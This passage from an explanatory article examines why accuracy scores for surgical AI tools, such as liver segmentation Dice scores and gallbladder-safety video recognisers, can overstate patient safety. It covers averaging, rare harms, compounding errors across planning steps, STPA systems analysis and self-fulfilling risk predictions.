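| Liver tissue | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Hepatic vein | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Portal vein | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Tumours | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The scores in the last column are higher partly because staff created the reference standard by editing the tool's outlines, so any part they left alone counted as perfect agreement. For the portal vein, the score rose from 0.74 to 0.98. The network may have done better on these ten patients, but staff also likely accepted outlines they would have drawn differently from scratch. The last column measures how much staff changed, which helps estimate the workload but is weaker evidence of accuracy.

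Tumours needed the most correction. Their mean score was 0.80, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.27. Because no score can exceed 1, a spread that wide means at least one of the ten patients scored below 0.5. In the 18 test patients, the tool found an average of 76.6% of each patient's tumours and typically marked one false tumour per patient. It labelled two of one patient's four harmless cysts as tumours.

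Missing a tumour 1 cm across barely affects the liver score, because the tumour's volume is only about 0.5 ml, or 0.03% of a 1,500 ml liver. It may not affect the tumour score much either. Suppose a patient has a 5 cm tumour on the right side of the liver and a 1 cm tumour on the left. If the tool outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one, the Dice score for all tumour tissue is 0.996. But if the surgeon plans to leave the left side in place, the operation will not remove all the cancer.

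The count of detected tumours is more informative here, since the tool found one of two. But every missed tumour lowers this count equally, even though missing a second tumour on the right might change nothing if the surgeon is going to remove that whole side anyway.

During clinical use, however, the tool marked three tumours smaller than 1 cm that radiologists had initially missed, and a radiologist later confirmed them as malignant. It also cut the time to prepare a 3D model from several hours to about 15 minutes. A tool that misses nearly a quarter of tumours can still help a radiologist who checks every scan, because the two may miss different ones. Olthof and colleagues write that staff should always check the outlines against a radiologist's annotations. They did not test the tool at another hospital.

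### Errors that disappear in an average

The best catalogue of scoring problems in surgical AI comes from research on video recorded during operations, so it is evidence of how scores can mislead, not of how well any planning tool performs. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports flaws that 92 experts, including the lead author, identified in data, in the choice of metrics and in the way researchers combine results. Their work extended Metrics Reloaded, an earlier framework for choosing image-analysis metrics to suit the clinical problem.

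The Dice score ignores the shape of an error. If two tools outline the same 14 ml tumour and each misses 1.35 ml of it, both score 0.95. But one might miss an even layer less than half a millimetre thick, while the other misses a finger of tumour 1 cm wide and 1.7 cm long that reaches towards a vein. A surgeon who planned a 1 cm margin around the outline would clear the tumour using the first outline but cut through it using the second.

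The two tools differ in boundary error. The largest gap between the tool's surface and the expert's, called the Hausdorff distance, is less than half a millimetre for the first tool and 17 mm for the second. But a single stray point far from the tumour can make this distance large even when the rest of the outline is good. Surgeons would need to see both the overlap and the boundary error, and to know which structure is next to the gap.

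Averaging over cases can also hide important errors. In an example from Reinke and colleagues, software outlines instruments throughout an operation, and its mean Dice score hides much lower scores in the two most important and complex phases. In their experiments on 2,231 video frames, the median Dice score was 0.34 lower in frames where instruments crossed than in the full set. For one algorithm, the drop was 0.52. Instruments crossed in only 260 frames, so these frames had little effect on the overall result.

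The same can happen in planning. If a tool scores 0.95 on 90 routine livers and 0.60 on 10 difficult ones, its mean score is still above 0.91. Olthof and colleagues found that tumours were hardest to outline in patients with previous liver treatment, very many tumours or poor scans, including scans of fatty livers. Prolonged chemotherapy can cause a fatty liver, and the Italian position paper cites a meta-analysis that linked moderate fat in the liver to more complications and deaths after surgery. The tool may therefore be least accurate for some of the patients whom an error would harm most.

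A result can also look more certain than it is. The 2,231 frames came from only ten operations, and frames from one operation resemble each other. When Reinke and colleagues took this into account, the confidence interval for the Dice score (the range of values compatible with the data) became 2.3 times as wide. For a task of recognising surgical actions, one interval became 13.3 times as wide. In planning studies, several tumours in one liver share a patient and a scan, so 100 tumours from 18 patients provide less information than 100 tumours from 100 patients.

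These problems are common in research on surgical AI. Reinke and colleagues examined 46 papers from a leading 2023 conference, 74% of which used surgical video. Only one reported confidence intervals. In 80%, it was unclear whether the researchers had considered clinical relevance when choosing metrics. A simpler check of 89 papers from 2025 found no systematic improvement.

*Beyond Algorithms* (Anastasio, 2026) argues that standard metrics can still work well when the scored task closely matches the clinical decision, such as flagging scans for faster human review. For the liver remnant, a closer match would be the share of patients whom the tool correctly places above or below their own minimum, with separate results for patients near it.

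### Why better recognition can lead to more false reassurance

Experts often disagree about difficult cases, and a standard built from their votes can hide another kind of error. The clearest evidence comes from a check during gallbladder surgery, after planning has finished. Surgeons who remove a gallbladder through small incisions risk cutting the bile duct. Before they clip anything, they should reach the critical view of safety. This means clearing the fat and fibrous tissue around the gallbladder's duct and artery, freeing the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and seeing that only two structures enter the gallbladder.

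In the preprint *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied software that analyzes the video and either confirms this view or prompts the surgeon to keep checking. They used 1,000 videos from 54 institutions. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video, and a video counted as sufficient if a majority marked each of the three criteria as met. The researchers called an insufficient video "disputed" if one of the three experts had marked all the criteria as met. In the training set, 135 of 495 insufficient videos (27%) were disputed.

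The usual way to limit false confirmations is to choose a threshold that lets the software confirm, on average, no more than 10% of insufficient videos. According to the preprint's mathematical argument, this limit concentrates the errors on disputed videos. The argument assumes that each video has a fixed number of experts in the pool who would pass it, that the three raters are drawn at random from that pool, and that, among videos with the same number of such experts, the draw is independent of the software's output.

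Suppose 8 of the 20 experts would pass a video. A random panel of three will include exactly one of those 8 experts 46% of the time and none of them 19% of the time. If only one of the 20 would pass the video, the figures are 15% and 85%. So when a panel rejects a video, its vote is usually split if 8 experts would pass the video, but usually unanimous if only one would.

A recogniser that has learned to judge videos as experts do will give the video that 8 experts accepted a higher score than the video that only one accepted. The insufficient videos that pass the threshold are those with the highest scores, and most of these are disputed. A worse recogniser makes more random errors, so it uses more of its 10% allowance on videos that almost any expert would reject.

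Under this assumption, Xiang and colleagues prove that, at a fixed average rate of false confirmation, the rule that confirms the largest number of sufficient videos also confirms the largest number of disputed ones. They also prove that if recognisers differ only in how much random noise they add to the experts' judgement, reducing the noise cannot lower the false-confirmation rate for disputed videos and can raise it. For example, if 27% of insufficient videos are disputed and the overall false-confirmation rate is held at 10%, cutting the rate for undisputed videos from 6% to 3% raises the rate for disputed videos from 21% to 29%.

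The proposed remedy is a stricter threshold. The researchers use the training videos to find the most permissive threshold that passes a statistical test in every group they want to protect. These groups include disputed videos, videos from particular countries and equipment makers, and sufficient videos in which the view has not yet appeared. The software does not need to identify which new videos are disputed, because it applies the same threshold to all videos.

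The researchers fixed their methods and thresholds before they downloaded the labels for 300 test videos. The main recogniser gave these results:

| Result on the test videos | Usual threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Other insufficient videos falsely confirmed | 17 of 199 | 5 of 199 |
| Sufficient videos confirmed in time | 35% | 10% |
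| Confirmations that were correct | 29 of 54 | 8 of 15 |

The usual threshold kept the overall rate close to 10%, as intended, but the rate for disputed videos was about 21%. The stricter threshold reduced it to 5%, although with only 39 videos the true rate could be as high as 15%. With the stricter threshold, the software confirmed only one in ten sufficient videos on time. About half of its confirmations were wrong under either threshold, because the stricter one removed correct confirmations along with false ones.

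The evidence that accuracy itself makes the problem worse is weaker than the proof might suggest. Across 11 recognisers in the training data, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, but the confidence interval for this correlation included zero. On the test videos, the less accurate of two recognisers confirmed 12 disputed videos and the more accurate one confirmed 8. These results do not contradict the theorem, because real recognisers differ in more than noise, but they limit what it can predict.

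Some disputed videos may be good ones whose three reviewers happened to disagree with most experts. Xiang and colleagues estimate that a majority of the full expert pool would reject 56% of the disputed videos confirmed by a recogniser about as accurate as theirs. For an ideal recogniser, the share falls to 23%, so in most of its supposed errors the software would agree with most experts and the panel of three would not. The evidence of danger is therefore stronger for present recognisers than for ideal ones. These estimates depend on a fitted model, because each video received votes from only three of the 20 experts. No surgeon used the system in the study, and the data did not record bile duct injuries.

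The same problem could arise outside video, for example in a planning tool that classifies tumours as resectable, if its developers used the majority vote of a small panel as the reference standard and limited only the average error. They could check for this by keeping the individual votes and reporting the error rate for split decisions separately. Many datasets contain only the final consensus, which makes this check impossible.

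### Harms too rare to appear in a test

A tool that makes no dangerous errors in testing could still make them in practice. If its rate of such errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3 divided by n. For 300 cases without an error, the bound is about 1%, so the tool could still fail in one patient in 100.

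| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows match the sizes of the groups in the liver MRI study. Ten flawless plans would have been compatible with a failure rate of one in four patients. The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed each failure, that the next patients resemble the tested ones and that the software stays the same. The same calculation applies to the stricter gallbladder check. The researchers would have needed at least 230 disputed training videos to show with 90% confidence that the false-confirmation rate for such videos is at most 1%, but they had 135.

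Showing that a tool makes a rare harm more common is even harder, because the harm also happens without the tool. Suppose 0.5% of patients suffer a particular serious injury under ordinary care and a tool doubles the rate to 1.0%. A randomised trial would need roughly 4,700 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual two-sided 5% significance level. With 300 patients per arm, the expected number of injuries would be 1.5 under ordinary care and 3 with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

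Severe liver failure is more common than that, at about 1.6% in the 2026 study of liver resections. A trial would still need about 1,400 patients per arm, or 2,800 in total, to detect a doubling to 3.2%. The 2026 study included only 1,748 operations over two decades.

Plan-changing errors are easier to study than deaths because they should be more common and a team can count them before anyone operates. If experts reviewed 300 plans and found 15 such errors, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%. The experts would also see what had gone wrong in each case, such as a tumour missed on the left or a remnant wrongly judged to be above or below its minimum size. The count cannot replace data on patients' outcomes, since clinicians might catch some of the errors and others might do no harm.

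## Why can a plan built from accurate parts be unsafe?

Good validation results for every planning tool a hospital uses don't show that the resulting plans are safe, because safety also depends on how the parts of a plan affect one another. Some other properties, such as weight, can be worked out from the parts alone. In the example Leveson and Thomas (2018) give in *STPA Handbook*, an engineer can weigh the pieces of an object separately and add the results.

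To get from "each subtask is accurate" to "the plan is safe", the hospital needs four more premises:

- The subtasks cover every hazard.
- Each output fits the assumptions of the next step.
- Errors are independent, or someone catches them.
- The surgeon can carry out the plan.

A Dice score or an AUROC for a single subtask does not establish any of these.

### How small error rates combine

Suppose each of the liver team's five jobs, from finding the lesions to choosing where to cut, is free of plan-changing errors in 95% of patients. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five jobs are free of them is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so nearly one plan in four would contain at least one such error.

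The five accuracy figures do not show whether the errors are independent. If the errors all occur in the same 5% of patients, 95% of plans are fully correct, but if no patient has more than one error, only 75% are. In practice, some errors probably coincide, because a poor scan or a liver altered by earlier treatment makes several of the jobs harder.

If later checks catch 80% of the errors at each step, whatever their cause, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%. If errors are independent, about 95% of plans (0.99⁵) are then fully correct. The last three columns of the table give the share of fully correct plans.

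| Checks | Errors left per step | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| Catch 80% of errors | 1% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Catch 40% of errors | 3% | 85% | 86% | 97% |

The third row is more realistic when the check relies on the same 3D model as the plan. For example, a surgeon might rotate the model on a screen to confirm that the planned cut avoids every major vein. If the segmentation software left out a vein, the plan still passes because the surgeon has checked it only against the model, not against the patient's actual anatomy. If half the errors at each step come from the model, and the check catches none of those but 80% of the others, it catches 40% of all errors. A radiologist who checks the original scan could catch some of the errors it misses.

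Errors can also spread from one step to the next. Software usually calculates the remnant percentage correctly from the outline, but if the outline is wrong, the percentage and any risk predicted from it will be wrong too. The surgeon sees an adequate remnant and a low predicted risk, which look like two reasons to operate, but both depend on the same misplaced line. Because these errors occur together, fewer plans contain an error than if the errors were independent, but each flawed plan is wrong in several places and still looks consistent.

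A safeguard can fail because of the fault it is meant to contain. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose battery manufacturer had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system that cleared smoke by opening valves, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not open and the crew could not effectively direct the smoke away from the cabin. Multiplying the chance of a battery fault by the chance of a valve fault would have badly underestimated the danger.

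The percentages in the table measure how often a plan is correct, not how often the patient is safe. Some errors are harmless, and a plan with all five steps correct can still fail for reasons outside them.

### What can go wrong in the liver case when the segmentation is perfect

The patient with colorectal metastases has a liver of 1,500 ml, and the left side, which would remain after surgery, measures 480 ml, or 32% of the total. The software could match the expert's outline exactly in each of the following situations. The first three are illustrations, and researchers have measured the last two in patients.

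**The scan is out of date.** The score compares the tool's outline with an expert's outline of the same scan, so the scan's age does not affect it. If a tumour doubles in volume every ten weeks, one that is 30 mm across on the scan will be about 34 mm across five weeks later. A surgeon who follows the plan would then lose nearly 2 mm of the safety margin on each side.

A plan built from accurate parts can be unsafe when a lesion does not appear in the images. If a small tumour on the left is invisible on CT, neither the expert nor the tool marks it. The tool's output matches the expert's and scores perfectly, but the surgeon leaves cancer behind. Better segmentation of the same CT would not help, although an MRI scan might show the tumour.

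**The model leaves out a vein.** Suppose the software labels only the largest veins, and the planned cut crosses a smaller one that drains 80 ml of the left side. If the surgeon divides this vein, blood can no longer drain properly from that part of the remnant. The remnant is still 32% of the liver, but the part with normal drainage is only 400 ml, or 27%.

A liver remnant can be large enough but work poorly. The review *Contemporary Surgical Management of Colorectal Liver Metastases* describes a study by de Graaf and colleagues of 55 patients who had a major liver resection after portal vein embolisation. Nine developed liver failure, including three with an adequate remnant volume. The numbers are small, but they show that meeting a volume threshold does not rule out liver failure.

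De Graaf's group measured function with hepatobiliary scintigraphy, a scan that measures how quickly each part of the liver takes up an injected radioactive tracer. *How Much Is Enough?* reports that liver cells take up one such tracer, mebrofenin, and pass it into the bile much as they do bilirubin, a natural waste product. A cutoff based on the remnant's uptake predicted liver failure better than volume did. However, the scan may overestimate the function of the left side and underestimate that of the right. This patient would keep the left side, so the error could make the operation look safer than it is. Combining the scan with SPECT, a three-dimensional form of the same imaging, improves its accuracy.

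**The liver changes shape during the operation.** The best measurements come from keyhole surgery, in which surgeons inflate the abdomen with gas. *Morphological changes on the human liver during minimally invasive surgery* (Nainamalai, Jenssen and colleagues, 2025) compared CT scans from before and during the operation in 15 patients in Oslo. Their tumours were being destroyed by ablation, not removed. On average, the liver shrank by 210 ml (12%) and moved 45 mm towards the head. The movement ranged from 12 to 78 mm, so a standard correction would not work for everyone.

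Poor segmentation is unlikely to explain these changes, because a radiologist corrected the deep-learning model's outlines and two surgeons reviewed the result. But the gas may not be the only cause. The earlier scans were up to five weeks old, the patients were at a different point in their breathing, and seven of them lay tilted during the operation. If both sides of the liver shrink by the same proportion, the remnant is still the same percentage of the liver, but the positions of the tumours and vessels no longer match the plan.

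Open surgery, which many right hemihepatectomies require, could change the liver differently. Nainamalai and colleagues cite a pig study that found significant changes in liver volume both after surgeons opened the abdomen and after they inflated it. The amount of change in pigs is a poor guide to the amount in people.

A change in the liver's shape between the scan and the operation can cause large errors in surgical navigation. *The effect of intraoperative imaging on surgical navigation for laparoscopic liver resection* tested software that lays a 3D model over the surgeon's live view. The average error was 38 mm with a model made from the preoperative scan and 19 mm with one made from a scan taken during the operation. The remaining error is still larger than many surgical margins.

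### The gap between the planned and the actual remnant

A surgeon may also have good reasons to depart from the plan, such as unexpected bleeding or a tumour that lies closer to a vessel than expected. The remnant may then differ from the one the software calculated.

The review *Challenges and Opportunities for Precision Surgery for Colorectal Liver Metastases* reports that estimated and actual liver remnants generally correlate well. But it also cites a study by Martel and colleagues in which the two differed by a clinically significant margin, defined as five percentage points either way, in 31% of patients. For the patient with a planned remnant of 32%, a five-point difference would mean an actual remnant of 27% or 37%. As with risk models, ranking patients well does not guarantee an accurate figure for each of them.

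The difference combines errors in the first measurement, changes in the liver since the scan, departures from the planned cut and errors in the second measurement. A better segmentation tool would reduce only some of these.

### Leveson's argument that safety belongs to the system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the general argument that reliable parts do not show that a system is safe. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012).

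One of her main examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. When the legs unfolded on the way down, the sensors produced false signals, as they normally did. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Both the legs and the software met their requirements, but the designers had not allowed for this interaction between them.

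Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause unplanned and unacceptable losses. A part can therefore be perfectly reliable and still contribute to an accident if its requirements are wrong for the situation. Conversely, segmentation software that often fails could be part of a safe system if it fails obviously, for example by refusing to outline a poor scan, and the team has another way to plan the operation.

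Leveson and Thomas explain when it is valid to analyse parts separately and then combine the results. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and it must be possible to examine the interactions two at a time. Surgical planning does not meet these conditions. A risk model that performed well with volumes measured by experts may do worse with volumes measured by software. Planning also involves feedback, because a high risk estimate can lead the surgeon to choose a smaller operation, which changes the remnant and therefore the risk.

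Leveson, in *Safety-III* (2026), applies the argument to healthcare. A laboratory can analyse a sample correctly, but flawed communication between the laboratory and the doctor can still harm the patient. She considers such communication failures harder to prevent than errors in the analysis.

### How STPA would find an unsafe interaction

Leveson's method for finding these problems is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). A team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, then identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that, under worst-case conditions, would lead to a loss. In the liver case, one loss is the patient's death, and one hazard is too little working liver after the operation.

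The team next draws a control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information they receive in return. Here, the surgical team directs the patient's treatment and receives the remnant percentage from the planning software and the chemotherapy record from the oncologist.

The third step is to take each decision or command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four categories for this. For the decision to approve the resection, they might give:

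| Category | Unsafe decision |
|---|---|
| The team does not make it | The team rejects surgery for a patient who could safely have it and has no better option |
| The team makes it | The team approves surgery when the remnant is too small for the present condition of the liver |
| Wrong time or order | The team approves surgery before it has the result of a necessary function test |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, because approval is a single decision |

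Each entry describes the patient's actual condition, not what the team believes about it. The fourth step is to work out why the team might make the unsafe decision, including why its beliefs might be wrong.

In the second row, for example, the software might measure the remnant correctly at 32% and display the figure in green because its default minimum is 30%. The oncologist then gives the patient an intensive course of chemotherapy and records it accurately, but the planning software is not connected to that record. Two months later, the surgeon sees the green figure and concludes that the remnant is large enough for this patient. But under the Italian recommendations, the minimum after intensive chemotherapy is 35%.

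The software has measured the volume accurately and used the colour its designers specified, and the oncologist's record is correct. Testing any one of these alone would reveal no fault. The danger comes from the combination of a fixed threshold, a missing connection between two computer systems, and a colour that the surgeon reasonably reads as approval.

A team using STPA would design against the possible misunderstanding rather than blame the surgeon for not checking the chemotherapy history. The team could require that the software never mark a remnant as adequate unless someone has entered the treatments given since the scan. It could test this by entering a patient who had chemotherapy after the scan and checking that the green marking disappears. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a different medical system, explains that analysts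 can write such requirements in a testable form.

Changing the display would probably help more than adding another reviewer, who would see the same green figure. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues more generally that the most effective safety measures eliminate hazards or make them much less likely by means other than redundancy.

Medical teams have used STPA mainly where several machines and professions have to work together. For *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, seven physicists and dosimetrists (specialists who plan radiation doses) mapped how data and commands passed between equipment from different manufacturers. They began before their hospital treated its first patient with the system and continued through the first year. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* extends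 the method to software that helps clinicians diagnose patients. It considers possible causes such as misleading explanations and clinicians misunderstanding how the software works.

STPA lists ways harm could occur but does not estimate how likely each one is. The list also depends on the people who draw the diagram, so if they leave out the oncologist, they may never find the problem with the green figure. Leveson and Thomas write that, in comparative evaluations, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive. A longer list of scenarios also does not by itself show that fewer patients come to harm.

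*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found six studies that used STPA and eleven that used fault trees, an older method. To build a fault tree, a team starts from a bad outcome and works back through the failures that could cause it. The team can then combine the probabilities of those failures, much as in the five-step calculation above. Fault trees can help a team decide which known failures to fix first, but their probabilities are only as reliable as the assumptions about how failures coincide.

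### When accurate parts are good evidence

Accuracy on each subtask still matters. If developers improve each of the five steps from 95% to 99%, the share of fully correct plans rises from 77% to 95% without any checks. Remnant volume is an incomplete measure of function, but it is still informative. *Regional Liver Function Assessment Using 99mTc-GSA SPECT/CT Scintigraphy* found that, among patients with bile duct tumours, those who developed liver failure had smaller remnants on average and worse results on functional measures. A tool that measures volume badly would deprive the surgeon of this evidence.

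Leveson accepts this point. *Safety-III* presents the systems approach as an addition to the study of individual components, which she still considers necessary.

Surgeons also correct many errors. They know the patient's history, compare the model with the original scans and can change the plan if the liver looks different during the operation. In the example with the green figure, many surgeons would remember the chemotherapy. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that people have often prevented accidents by departing from procedures that were unsafe in the circumstances. A calculation that leaves out such corrections will overestimate the harm, but a hospital would need to measure how often its own clinicians catch errors before relying on them.

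Accurate parts can support a conclusion about the whole plan if someone tests the assumptions that connect the two. For example, the remnant calculation assumes that the surgeon will remove roughly the part of the liver marked in the plan. *Semi-automated computed tomography Volumetry can predict hemihepatectomy specimens' volumes* tested this assumption by comparing planned volumes with the volumes and weights of 24 specimens that surgeons had removed. A comparison with an expert's outline could not have tested it. A function test checks whether the remaining tissue works, and a new scan checks whether the anatomy has changed since the last one.

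The same applies to newer systems in which a language model chooses and runs several imaging tools in turn. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* that a successful tool call does not show that the system chose the right tool, interpreted the output correctly or improved clinicians' work. Researchers have to test each of these separately, under conditions that match the claim they want to make.

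A hospital can also test the whole sequence by running all five steps on the same 100 past patients, passing each tool's real output to the next step, and having experts judge the final plans using all the information available before surgery. If 77 plans were fully correct, the true rate would plausibly be between about 68% and 85%, compared with about 89% to 98% if 95 were correct. These ranges don't overlap, so 100 patients would be enough to tell the two results apart without assuming that errors are independent.

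The experts would still miss a tumour that no scan had shown, and they could not tell how far the liver would move during the operation. To find these problems, the hospital would have to compare its plans with what surgeons found and with what happened to the patients afterwards.

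## Does an accurate prediction tell a surgeon what to do?

Risk models predict what will happen to a patient under the care that similar patients have received. Surgeons have to choose between kinds of care, so they need to know what would happen under each one. If a model correctly gives a patient a 12% risk of death after an operation, the surgeon still can't decide whether to operate from that number alone. That risk is acceptable for someone with a perforated bowel, who would almost certainly die without surgery, but far too high for someone with occasional pain from gallstones.

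Many patients have more than two options, and the best one can depend on what the patient wants. The figures below are invented and describe options for a patient with colorectal metastases in the right side of the liver.

| Option | Dies within 90 days | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Right hemihepatectomy | 12% | 45% |
| Smaller operation that removes each tumour separately | 4% | 35% |
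| Chemotherapy alone | 2% | 10% |

A patient who wants the best chance of being alive in five years would choose the hemihepatectomy. A patient who mainly wants to attend a daughter's wedding in two months might choose chemotherapy. Someone who most fears having to move into a nursing home could not use this table to choose, because it does not include that outcome. A model that predicts death after a hemihepatectomy supplies one of the table's six figures.

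Cheang, Han and Jie (2026) similarly argue in *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* that when a tumour is found at colonoscopy, a clinician cannot decide from accuracy figures alone whether the patient needs an operation, which one, or whether drug treatment should come first.

In symbols, let Y₁ be the outcome if the surgeon operates and Y₀ the outcome if not, with 1 standing for death. For a patient with characteristics X, surgery lowers the risk of death by

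P(Y₀ = 1 | X) − P(Y₁ = 1 | X)

A surgical risk calculator estimates P(Y₁ = 1 | X) at best, while the decision depends on the difference.

### Why records of operated patients cannot supply the comparison

The databases behind surgical risk calculators usually contain only people who had an operation, so they don't show how similar patients fare without one. The Cleveland Clinic's platform for spine patients, for example, draws on past operations. Such data can help compare one procedure with another, but not surgery with physiotherapy.

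Even the estimate of risk after surgery applies only to the kind of patient surgeons already accept. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients whose records all describe them as frail. The surgeons meet them, watch them walk, and operate on the 40 who seem sturdier. Four of the 40 die, so a model fitted to these operations estimates a 10% risk of death for every frail patient. If the surgeons had also operated on the other 60, 24 of them (40%) would have died, and the death rate for all 100 would have been 28%.

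The model is accurate for the patients surgeons now choose to operate on, but it becomes dangerous if someone uses it to justify operating on patients they now turn down. External validation at another hospital may not reveal this problem, because surgeons there probably select patients in much the same way.

Adding the records of patients who had no operation does not solve this by itself. Suppose 30 of the 60 rejected patients, or 50%, die without surgery. Comparing that with the 10% among operated patients suggests that surgery lowers the risk by 40 percentage points. For these 60 patients, surgery would actually lower it by 10 points, from 50% to 40%. The other 30 points arise because the surgeons chose healthier patients to operate on.

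Researchers can compare treatments fairly by randomly assigning similar patients to surgery or another treatment. Where that is impossible, they can adjust for the reasons behind each surgeon's choice, but only if those reasons were recorded. Details such as how well the patient was walking are often missing from the records.

### How a harmful model can look accurate

Using a prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 frail and 100 fit patients, and 40 of the frail and 10 of the fit die. Developers build a model that correctly predicts a 40% risk of death for frail patients and 10% for fit ones. The surgeons decide that 40% is too high and stop operating on frail patients. The next 200 patients are just like the last, but 60 of the 100 frail patients die of their untreated disease.

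The last column of the table shows another possibility, in which the operation does the frail patients more harm than good and only 20 of them die without it.

| | Everyone has surgery | Frail refused, surgery was helping them | Frail refused, surgery was harming them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 frail patients | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Deaths among 100 fit patients | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All deaths | 50 | 70 | 30 |
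| AUROC of the frail/fit split | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived. When everyone has surgery, 48% of these pairs have a frail patient who died and a fit one who survived. Another 44% are ties (both frail or both fit), which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.70. After the surgeons refuse to operate on the frail patients whom surgery was helping, it rises to 0.77 because a larger share of the deaths are among the frail. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that its model had improved, even though 20 more patients had died. In the last column, the model appears to have got worse, although 20 fewer patients died.

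The hospital's old records are the same in both cases. They show 40 deaths among 100 frail patients who had surgery and include no frail patients who did not. So no test on those records could show whether refusing surgery to frail patients would prevent 20 deaths or cause 20 more.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once clinicians act on it, and harmful if a group of patients then does worse than before. Their proof covers a deliberately simple case:

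- There is one treatment, which a patient either gets or does not get, and one yes-or-no outcome.
- The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, such as frailty.
- Before the model, clinicians treated everyone or no one.
- Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this separates the two groups.
- The mix of patients stays the same, and each group includes people with and without the outcome.

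In the surgical example, the model predicts survival, and surgeons operate only on patients it predicts are likely to survive. If the operation improves survival both for these patients and for the rest, the model is always self-fulfilling, however well or badly it ranked patients beforehand. If every patient used to have the operation, using the model is also harmful, because surgeons now withhold a useful treatment from the patients with poor predictions.

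If no one used to have the operation, the same rise in AUROC would be good news. Fit patients would benefit from the operation and frail patients would be no worse off, so the gap between the groups would widen because the fit did better. A hospital therefore has to know whom its surgeons treated before in order to interpret a change in AUROC.

The paper illustrates the problem with a hypothetical hospital that offers radiotherapy to people near the end of life. To spare patients needless side effects, the hospital predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour is growing and treats those likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the patients who benefit least, even though its model still separates long from short survivors. Doctors do use prognosis in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the Manchester score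 for small cell lung cancer is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

Calibration is more sensitive than the AUROC to this kind of change. The model gave frail patients a 40% risk, and 60% of them died once surgeons stopped operating. The paper proves that if a model calibrated on the old records changes treatment decisions, it can stay calibrated only if the treatment does not affect the outcome for the patients whose decisions changed. But poor calibration does not show whether patients did better or worse. The prediction of 40% is also off by 20 percentage points in the last column of the table, where the observed rate is 20%.

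Refitting the model to the hospital's new records, the usual remedy for poor calibration, could make things worse. The refitted model would give frail patients a predicted risk of 60%, and calibration would be excellent again, but that 60% is the risk without surgery. A surgeon who mistakes it for the risk of operating will be even more certain that frail patients should not have an operation.

The theorem shows that a harmful model can pass these checks, but it does not establish how often this happens. Simulations in the same paper produced harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, sometimes with a rise in AUROC of more than 0.1, but they used no patient data. In practice, surgeons rarely operate on everyone, and they consider many characteristics at once rather than mechanically following a threshold. The paper leaves such cases to future work.

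Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a comparative trial for hospitals that want to know whether their model helps, with a random selection of clinicians given access to it. They recommend that developers build models that predict a patient's outcome under a stated treatment, or that directly estimate how much difference the treatment makes.

### Thresholds and net benefit

A team needs a threshold to act on a probability, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Cheang and colleagues give the example of tools that judge from colonoscopy images how deeply an early cancer has grown. Missing a deep cancer can lead to incomplete removal, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary major surgery.

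Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a measure that takes these consequences into account in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts from the threshold probability, pₜ, at which acting and not acting seem equally good. Let B be the benefit of acting for a patient who would have the event, and H the harm of acting for a patient who would not. At the threshold the two balance:

pₜ × B = (1 − pₜ) × H

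so H/B = pₜ/(1 − pₜ). A team that books an intensive-care bed whenever the risk of a complication is above 15% is treating an unnecessary bed as 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, times as important as a necessary one. In other words, it will accept between five and six unnecessary beds for each necessary one.

The net benefit of a model in n patients is then

TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

where TP (true positives) is the number of flagged patients who have the event, and FP (false positives) is the number of flagged patients who do not.

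In the earlier example of 1,000 surgical patients, a software error doubled every patient's predicted odds. At the 15% threshold, the correct model flags the 200 high-risk patients, of whom 50 have the complication. Its net benefit is 50/1,000 − (150/1,000) × 0.176, or 0.024. The table compares using this model with three other ways to allocate beds.

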